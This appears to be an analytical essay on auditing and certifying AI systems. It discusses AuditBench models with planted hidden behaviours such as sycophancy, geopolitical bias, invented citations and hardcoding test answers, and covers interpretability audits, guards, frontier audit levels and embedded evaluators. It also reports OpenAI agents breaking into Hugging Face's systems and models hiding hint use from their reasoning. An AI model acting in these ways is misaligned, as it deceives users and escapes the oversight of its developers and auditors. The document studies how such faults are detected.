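*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a much larger collection of models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that anyone can download, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some invent citations when asked for sources on AI safety. Others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in whether they learned it from documents describing it or from example conversations, and in how firmly they resist questions about it.

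The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small language model. It could converse with the target model, and in most of the experiments it had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them was right. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool in addition to conversation | Uses the internals? | Success rate |
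|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuations of many plain texts | No | 58.0% |
| Many simulated messages from users | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies with a prescribed opening | No | 51.6% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

With the most successful tool, another language model writes the openings of up to 100 varied texts. The target model continues each one as if completing a document rather than replying to someone, and the investigator looks through all the results for anything odd. This is still a black-box method, since it uses only inputs and outputs.

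The five tools that used the models' internals had mixed results. They included a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in ordinary words. On models that had learned from documents and resisted questions less firmly, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those that had learned from conversations, they made little difference. On the more resistant models, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

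The interpretability tools were very useful in some individual cases. In one version of a model that was selectively sceptical about laws regulating AI, the investigator discovered this behaviour in only one of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

The kind of model made at least as much difference as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

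These success rates also give a rough idea of what a clean audit would be worth. Suppose an auditor rejects every model in which she finds a hidden fault and never rejects a sound one. If she finds 35.5% of the faults, 64.5% of the bad models still pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, like the lax certifier's. If she finds 58%, the ratio is about 2.4. In the market where 80 of 100 systems are acceptable, 86% of the systems she passes would be acceptable at the lower detection rate, and about 90% at the higher rate.

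That calculation makes the audit look more reliable than it is, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. The investigator never had to conclude that a model was sound, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A certifier who reported ten suspected behaviours for every model would reject them all, including the sound ones. Researchers can measure how often auditors wrongly flag sound models only by including some in the test, as Taylor and colleagues did.

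The experiment has other limits. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own during training, because this kind of planting changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. But a stronger investigator would probably find more of the planted behaviours. All the main results also come from variants of one base model, and the tools may work differently on others.

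### From a clue to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

In some runs, the investigator could ask the target to continue plain texts one at a time, without another model to write the openings. It never used this tool in two thirds of those runs, and it then succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the automated version reliably exposed.

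A tool can also distract the investigator. When the investigator had read Petri's records, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, it pursued ideas from the records, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. Steering the target towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

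In other cases, the investigator had the right evidence but couldn't see what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers in the test. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Confirming that a clue fits a known fault is much easier than working out the fault from the clue.

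A standard that requires auditors to inspect a model's internals with a sparse autoencoder is easy to understand and check, but an auditor could meet it, have the decisive feature on her screen and still pass a faulty model. A better standard might require auditors to first show how well they can identify models with known faults when these are mixed with sound ones. Their success rate would depend on the models chosen, but it would give certificate buyers some estimate of how often a bad system would have passed.

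### Whether auditors need white-box access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. They pointed out that auditors with access to the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that cause harm, study the mechanisms behind a behaviour, and retrain the model to see what else it can do. They also wanted auditors to have information from outside the model, such as documentation and training data.

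AuditBench supports the claim that black-box access is insufficient, since even the best black-box tool missed 42% of the planted behaviours. It gives much less support to the idea that internal tools would catch the rest, because on average they did worse than the best black-box tools on every kind of model where they helped at all. But it tested only some of the methods that Casper and colleagues had in mind. The investigator couldn't retrain the models or read their training data, which was available to all three successful teams in Marks's game.

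The contrast between black-box and white-box access can also mislead. The investigator's ordinary conversations needed only the API access that most companies already offer customers. Having the model continue plain text, or writing the start of its reply, may need the developer's permission, even though neither requires access to the weights. An auditor who has that permission and can read the model's hidden reasoning might do better than one who has the weights but little time to study them.

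So premise 4 is too strong, but a weaker version of it holds. Auditors can sometimes discover from a model's internals that it reaches its outputs on the wrong grounds, but they can't yet use the internals of a large model to rule this out. A certificate depends on ruling it out, because it records that the auditor found nothing wrong.

Some of the newest research looks for evidence in the training process. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to state in plain language what a language model's training rewarded. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a reward model, which is itself a learned system that nobody can read. The method approximates its score for a response y to a prompt x by a simple function C of a few objectives:

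reward(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y))

Each r is a score for something a person can judge, such as how concise a response is.

To find the objectives, the method compares responses from versions of the model saved during training. A language model proposes descriptions of how the responses change. The method keeps the description that best accounts for the rewards, then repeats the process on prompts where the descriptions so far explain the rewards poorly. Other language models check that people could apply each description consistently. With several popular reward models, the resulting lists captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case study, the method revealed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, a change that other methods rarely detected.

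An auditor could compare such a list with a written standard line by line, so it would be worth asking developers for one. She would need the saved versions and the reward signal, which few outsiders have. The list could also leave out a rare but serious incentive, even if it accounts for 90% of the reward's behaviour. And a model can learn something other than what its training rewarded. For example, training rewarded the pedestrian network for giving the right labels, but the network learned to look for stripes.

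## Whether a certifier needs to understand the system

Hospitals face a similar problem to an auditor who can't rule out a fault by reading a network. They can't inspect a surgeon's brain before letting her operate, and their doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how the drugs work. They rely instead on exams, trials, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw permission. Perhaps a certifier likewise needs only good evidence that a network works, without knowing how. If so, the sceptic is wrong to treat reading the internals as the only way to catch a bad system.

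### The case from medicine and human judgment

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilize mood, although neither researchers nor doctors can explain why it works. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) takes this example from London. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, London thinks that decisions without a theory behind them are common in medicine, and that accuracy confirmed by observation matters most.

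Explanations can also mislead. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because their theory of how the cancer spread implied that taking more tissue would save more lives. Clinical trials later showed that smaller operations worked just as well.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that insisting on interpretable models at the cost of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". It points out that doctors may prefer a model they can understand. If doctors ignore a black box that finds 95 of 100 tumours, it does less good than a readable model that finds 90. *“Just” accuracy?* objects on grounds of fairness, arguing that when a hospital rations a treatment, the patient who goes without it deserves an explanation. That is a good reason to demand explanations in such cases, but it doesn't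 show that an unexplained system is unreliable.

Human experts give reasons for their decisions, but in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people often invent these reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven, dishevelled one. The checker would presumably cite the applicant's income. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they think it is a double standard to demand an account of a machine's inner workings when nobody asks how a judge's neurons produced a ruling. They want explanations to give the kind of reasons people use to justify actions, such as "his debts are too high for his income".

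This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't help a certifier much. If the algorithm's stated reasons are only as trustworthy as the credit checker's, they are poor evidence of how the algorithm decides.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results. She can judge this from how people have tested the algorithm, how well it works when conditions change, its record in use and what experts think of it. They add that a trustworthy result doesn't settle what she ought to do with it. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, go further and argue that if AI systems become more reliable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow them.

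If a system can be certified on reliability alone, it matters much less that auditors can't read its internals, but someone still has to establish that the system is reliable.

### The Open-Box Fallacy

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, turn this reply into a proposal for regulators. They accept that looking inside a model can provide useful evidence, but they consider it a fallacy to make such evidence the deciding condition for letting anyone use the model. A surgeon's licence depends on evidence that she is competent in a defined role, and on institutions that watch her results and can stop her, rather than on a theory of her cognition.

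They also argue that approval should be for a particular use, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but consultants who used it on one complex management problem were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution.

Their proposal has six conditions:

- Domain: the approval covers a stated use, such as driving on city streets in daylight.
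- Independent checks: someone other than the maker can check the system's outputs.
- Monitoring: someone looks for failures and declining performance after release.
- Accountability: a named person or company answers for this use of the system.
- Contestability: the people it affects can get reasons and appeal.
- Revocation: the regulator or operator has decided in advance what would lead to withdrawal, and who would order it.

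Each condition scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if it isn't. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

score = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A system that meets five of the six conditions but has no plan for withdrawal would average 83%. It still wouldn't be approved, because approval depends on the lowest score, which is 0. A company can't make up for the missing plan with a better appeals process. Even a score of 1 only allows an institution to consider the system.

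Konrad and colleagues illustrate the conditions by judging how well existing rules meet them in five fields:

| Field | Domain | Checks | Monitoring | Accountability | Appeal | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | strong | strong | weak | strong | partial | partial |
| Credit | strong | partial | weak | strong | strong | partial |
| Employment | strong | partial | partial | partial | partial | weak |
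| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | partial | partial | strong | partial | weak | partial |
| Criminal justice | partial | weak | weak | strong | weak | weak |

Every field has at least one weak point, and one for AI medical devices is monitoring after sale. A review cited by Konrad and colleagues found that, according to the devices' documents, only 62 of 692 AI medical devices authorised in the United States (9.0%) had a prospective study planned or under way to monitor them after sale. Konrad and colleagues say that lacking such a study would block approval under their rule, so most of these devices would fail. Their comparison with surgeons therefore describes institutions that society would still have to build for AI.

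A bad system could also meet all six conditions. The carmaker whose network looks for zebra crossings could state its domain, publish its crash reports, name a responsible director and set a threshold for withdrawal. Most of the conditions limit how long a bad system stays in use. Only the independent checks could prevent its release, and their value depends on how often they catch bad systems.

Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal activity and how well the model's outputs reflected them. They take this as evidence that people can understand a model without being able to correct it. But the gap is also a reason to inspect a model's internals, since it suggests that an auditor could notice dangers missing from the outputs. Konrad and colleagues grant that inspection may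 be the only reliable way to detect deceptive goals.

### How networks differ from surgeons and medicines

The comparison with medicine holds only where a modest failure rate is acceptable. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 1,000 for the rate of that reaction. That may be good enough for a cancer drug, because the disease is worse than the reaction, but a car that missed one pedestrian in 1,000 would be too dangerous. For aircraft software, where failures must be far rarer, regulators do ask engineers to show that they understand the design.

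A drug trial is informative because it samples the kind of patients whom doctors will treat. Pharmacies sell the same molecule that the researchers tested, and human bodies are similar enough that we can learn a good deal about the next 3,000 patients from the first 3,000. A certifier can also sample from a driverless taxi's actual use, but can hardly do so for a general-purpose chatbot.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, objects that opaque human reasoning and opaque machine reasoning hide different things. Human decision-making evolved slowly and is much the same from one person to the next, so we have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems are diverse and change quickly. Hill accepts that an AI might explain itself as well as a person does, but thinks a plausible explanation could disguise a process that would alarm us. A racist recruiter discriminates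 in predictable ways, whereas software may discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways.

Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency. But his argument seems to support a higher standard of evidence, and transparency is only one source of evidence. Regulators approve drugs, which have no human psychology, after testing them on patients. A test as short as a twenty-question exam would not be enough to approve a drug, and a network needs similarly thorough testing.

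A patient can also question a doctor about an opaque decision, a difference that *AI in Cardiac Imaging* mentions. Language models can now answer such questions too, but the experiments with hints showed that their explanations often leave out what influenced the answer.

Copying makes a bigger difference. Suppose a surgeon has a habit that injures one patient in 100, and she operates on 25 patients a month. If the hospital takes a month to notice and stop her, she will most likely have injured nobody. If 1,000 such surgeons used a surgical planning program with the same flaw, they would injure about 250 patients in that month.

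But the program also produces evidence 1,000 times as fast. The surgeon takes a year to operate on 300 patients, while the program's users reach that number in about nine hours. The copies are identical, so every injury counts towards the same record if someone collects the reports. Regulators can therefore remove much of this difference by requiring a gradual release. If only ten surgeons used the program in the first month, the flaw would injure two or three patients.

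A gradual release helps much less with very rare faults. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's operators will have seen all its faults and can correct them. The second system's operators will have seen only about 1% of its faults, so correcting those would hardly change the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby think that difficult driving situations resemble the second case.

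Developers can also alter a model overnight, whereas a drug company that alters a molecule has made a different drug. Regulators can address this difference by approving one version and forbidding unannounced updates. In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues want certification to follow a model through all its changes, which would be expensive for a developer who updates the model every week.

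Punishment is harder to replace. The fear of losing her licence gives a surgeon a reason to take care when nobody is watching, and no fine will have that effect on a network. A fine can still make the manufacturer test more. But a carmaker may not know that its network looks for stripes, whereas a surgeon often knows when she is cutting corners. If the network then caused an accident, the carmaker would pay compensation, but the threat of having to pay would not have prevented the accident.

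So regulators can slow the copying, freeze the version and make a company liable, but they can't supply long experience of how such a system goes wrong. They can partly avoid the problem by certifying something other than the model's reasoning.

### Approving one use

A certifier can approve a system for one use in one operating domain. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in 2015 that shows why the use matters. A neural network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death rated those with asthma as lower risk than the others. This matched the hospital records, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them.

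Suppose that 5% of the patients with asthma died with this care, that 15% would have died without it, and that 10% of the other patients died. A hospital could safely use the network to forecast deaths under its usual treatment. But if it used those forecasts to decide whom to send home, it would send the patients with asthma home first, and three times as many of them would die. A certificate for "assessing pneumonia" would cover both uses, but a certifier could exclude the unsafe one, without knowing how the network weighs asthma, by certifying it only for forecasting deaths under usual treatment.

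A narrow use also makes the hazards easier to list. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice system doesn't need to give instructions for making chemical weapons, so its developers can block all such requests.

The certificate also has to cover the behaviour that people care about. Anisetti and colleagues tried their scheme on a malware detector, to check whether the detector would still work if attackers disguised their activity. The training data passed because it contained no samples planted by an attacker. The training process failed because the developers had used neither of two techniques that make a model harder to fool. The finished detector also failed, catching none of the disguised samples when the standard required more than 95%.

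Anisetti and colleagues would allow separate certificates for the data, the process and the model, so this detector could have received a robustness certificate for its training data while missing every disguised attack. Applying Konrad and colleagues' weakest-condition rule to the three parts would have prevented that.

Approving a system for a particular use fails when people or circumstances take it outside that use. A hospital might buy the pneumonia network to forecast deaths and gradually begin using it to discharge patients. Konrad and colleagues propose measuring the share of real queries that fall inside the approved domain, but a share of 98% would still leave 2,000 of every 100,000 queries outside the approval. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a system has to detect when it has left its domain, as when a car approved for clear weather enters fog, and that this detection needs its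 own assurance. Narrowing the use also does nothing about faults inside the domain, such as a car failing to detect a man who crosses a city street in daylight outside a marked crossing.

### Checking each output

For some tasks, people can check a system's output without understanding the system. If a model gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, regardless of how the model produced it.

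Proof assistants do this for mathematics. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and then writes:

2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

The proof assistant confirms that this step follows from the rules of arithmetic. The result is twice a whole number, so it is even. If the model had written 2(m × n) on the right, the proof assistant would have rejected the step. A test with m and n both equal to 2 would have missed the mistake, since both sides would equal 8.

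If the proof assistant is sound, a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. This holds even if the model is opaque, its developer changed it overnight, and a million copies are running. A bad model will only produce fewer proofs that pass, so certifiers can concentrate on the proof assistant, which is ordinary software.

Someone still has to state the problem correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method in which a language model translates requirements from ordinary language into a formal one, and a verification tool reports errors until the translation passes. A translation can still be wrong after it passes. For example, if a shop may sell a product to anyone aged 18 or over and the model writes "age > 18", the tool may find no inconsistency, even though the rule excludes 18-year-olds. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that a simulator designed for conventional aeroplanes might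 not be able to handle one with different left and right sides.

Much advice can't be checked quickly or easily. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a lay person could verify an "AI doctor's" explanation of its advice. Chan would let doctors use a black box only where they can confirm its answers independently, as they would a spellchecker's, or where the patient's situation is desperate. But confirming an answer can take as long as working it out. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan and ten minutes to check the network's reading, the hospital saves no time. If she spends only two minutes because the network is usually right, she is no longer checking it independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely.

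Some answers are also much easier to check than others. A doctor can check a network's report of a tumour by taking a sample from that spot, but if the network reports no tumour, she has no particular spot to sample. For the pedestrian network, the dangerous answer is likewise the negative one, "nobody there", and the only way to check it is to look at the whole street again.

### Guarding the learned part

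Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding learned components with simpler software that engineers can certify in the ordinary way. This software, which they call a guard, checks the system while it runs and takes over if something goes wrong. The learned components can then be completely opaque, provided that they can't override the guard.

Their simplest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain region of airspace. Suppose a learned system flies it at 20 metres a second, and ordinary navigation software measures its distance from the boundary once a second. The aircraft needs up to 150 metres to turn back, it can travel 20 metres between measurements, and each measurement may be wrong by 10 metres. The guard therefore has to act at 180 metres:

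`if distance_to_boundary < 180: turn_back()`

An assessor can trace this line to the hazard and test it as she would test the braking code in an ordinary car. She can then certify that the aircraft will stay inside the region, even if she knows nothing about the network that flies it. The certificate wouldn't cover a crash inside the region, so the operator would have to keep people out of the area below it.

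Engineers can sometimes make a guard possible by changing the system's job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on an isolated track, where it wouldn't need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic.

An ordinary road is much harder, because the guard has to detect what is in front of the car. A simple guard could use radar and brake for any large object, but this would address only some of the 37 categories in an accident classification that Bloomfield and Rushby cite. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections.

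A simple guard also brakes when it shouldn't. The main system might correctly identify a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. To distinguish a box from a child, the guard would need learned perception, and the certifier would again have to check a system whose reasoning is opaque. If the guard used the main network's perception instead, it would miss any person the network missed.

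Bloomfield and Rushby's compromise is to add a middle layer, an idea they borrow from nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down in an emergency. A car could similarly have a second learned system that slows down or changes lanes early, with a simple, certified emergency brake behind it. If the brake would otherwise intervene once every 100 hours and the middle layer prevented nine out of ten of these interventions, the brake would intervene once every 1,000 hours. The certificate would still depend on the brake, and would cover only the dangers that the brake can detect and prevent.

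Guards for language models have the same problem with perception, because whether an answer is harmful may depend on facts outside the text. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a user who asks a model to rewrite an essay. The user may be a non-native speaker who wants to improve her own writing, or a student who wants to pass off another person's work as his own. The essay and the request could be identical in both cases, so a guard with access only to the conversation could not determine which request to block.

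## Audits of the most capable models

The general-purpose language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are hard to confine in the way that a regulator can limit a driverless taxi to certain streets, or engineers can use a short, simple guard to keep an aircraft inside a region. The same model may write a wedding speech, advise someone on her medication and run commands on a company's servers, so an operating domain that covered all its uses would exclude very little. Developers also change these models often. Because nobody has agreed on detailed requirements for the models, outside experts who examine them usually produce a report rather than a certificate.

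Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a way to make such reports more trustworthy. They call a system "frontier" if it performs no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against whatever standards exist. Miles Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of auditing, so they know the work well but would also benefit from more demand for it.

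### Why one model is too little to audit

An auditor can be right about the model she examined and still be wrong about the danger the company poses. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose she tests a public chatbot for three weeks and finds that it refuses to help people break into computers. Her finding could mislead in at least four ways:

- The company may also use a more dangerous model internally, with fewer safeguards.
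- Engineers may give the chatbot a new tool or loosen a filter after she leaves.
- The chatbot may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but still contribute to the harm when a program links many of its answers together.
- A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

The proposal would therefore have auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. This would correct a real mistake, but it would also give auditors much more to read that is unrelated to how a model computes its answers. For example, an auditor can easily establish who has to sign off a release. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditors tend to examine what is most legible instead of what matters most to the risk.

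### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, the auditor mostly accesses the model through an API, the interface other software uses to send it requests.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through an API, with and without safety filters; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her |
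| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals; logs, safety documents and staff interviews | That her samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving her |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

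Brundage and colleagues give an example of what an auditor might conclude at each level. At level 1, she could report that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she could report that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

At level 3, the auditor could also state that the company had done no hidden training runs above an agreed size. She would establish this through compute accounting, which means tracking what the company's chips were used for. If the chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter and the records account for only 70, the company might have used the other 30 to train a model that no auditor has seen. At level 4, hardware records would show whether the company had obeyed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even if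 it had tried to evade them. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Only the first of these conclusions is about what a model can do. The others are mainly about whether the company did what it claims. Checking those claims is valuable because a dishonest developer can spoil any test. But even an honest developer may not understand its own model. Even at level 3, the remaining uncertainties include possible unknown weaknesses in the best methods of making models behave as intended.

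Suppose 20 of 100 systems are unacceptable. In 5 of them the company knows about the fault and hides it, and in the other 15 nobody knows about it. Suppose also that auditors find 60% of the unknown faults at every audit level. If a level 1 audit misses all the hidden faults, 11 unacceptable systems pass. If a level 4 audit catches them all, 6 unacceptable systems still pass, and the share of approved systems that are acceptable rises from 88% to 93%. More access and time would probably also help auditors find more of the unknown faults, but the auditing experiments with planted behaviours showed that the available tools are unreliable even with access to a model's internals.

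Level 1 audits were already possible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended them for all frontier systems and wanted the most advanced developers to move up to level 2 soon. They said levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought large investments might make level 3 ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. They estimated very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year.

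### Findings that lapse

A finding about a model that keeps changing soon goes out of date, whatever the level of the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. Auditors might examine a company's decision-making once a year, review each new release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

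This would be stricter than the European Union's certificates for high-risk systems, which can last for years unless the provider substantially modifies the system. It would also be hard to administer. If a developer makes a material change every two weeks and an audit takes three weeks, the finding lapses before the audit is finished. The developer could call most of its changes immaterial, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on what counts as material. To find out whether retraining had changed a model materially, an auditor would have to test it again, which is much of the work of a new audit.

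### Auditors inside the companies

Until recently, auditors mostly worked from outside. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access, including to the model's raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. This arrangement fits level 1 fairly well.

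In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that three outside researchers investigated and had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Auditors who depend on such agents have to trust systems whose reasoning is also opaque.

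The incident increased pressure for closer inspection. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic began giving a team from METR such access in October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It wants these evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company.

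Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

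Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That would address secrecy, but evaluators would still face the same opacity as Anthropic's own staff.

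### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
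| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings, so it is closer to consulting than to auditing. Transluce will examine the tests as well as the models, so its work checks construct validity. It is the assessor most likely to notice if OpenAI's test for deception measures something else.

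Apollo will assess four claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo could refute the third claim with a single example from the logs, but to support it, Apollo would have to show that it had searched enough of the logs with a method that would have recognised an attempt. The experiments in which models exploited hints but seldom mentioned them in their written reasoning give some reason to doubt the fourth claim.

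The critics' main complaint is that OpenAI has not given the assessors what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes both. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and must approve each member of some of the teams.

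OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise itself, and one assessor agrees with them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. The six-week pilot starts in early December. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge how much the refusals matter. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

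The restrictions on publishing may matter more than those on access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, but the public will learn nothing directly from Transluce about a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

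None of the four assessments in this first phase checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out, so even full access would leave this unchecked. An auditor can check compliance with those rules without understanding the model, and the example conclusion at level 2 was about such compliance.

### What American laws ask auditors to judge

These programmes are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. On that reading, auditors would judge the company's procedures, and a company with good procedures could do well even if its model behaved badly.

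California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors, which Random Lengths News summarises. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that judge how safe an AI system or model is, so it is mainly about the model. AB 1405 sets up a state registry for auditors who check whether systems and models comply with state law, so what they judge depends on the law they are checking against. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

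Neither description includes a level of risk that a model must stay below. A panel of four experts appointed by Newsom addressed this gap on 18 November by recommending that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Auditors would judge the model against the state's standards. They would also judge some of the company's procedures, because developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down dangerous models.

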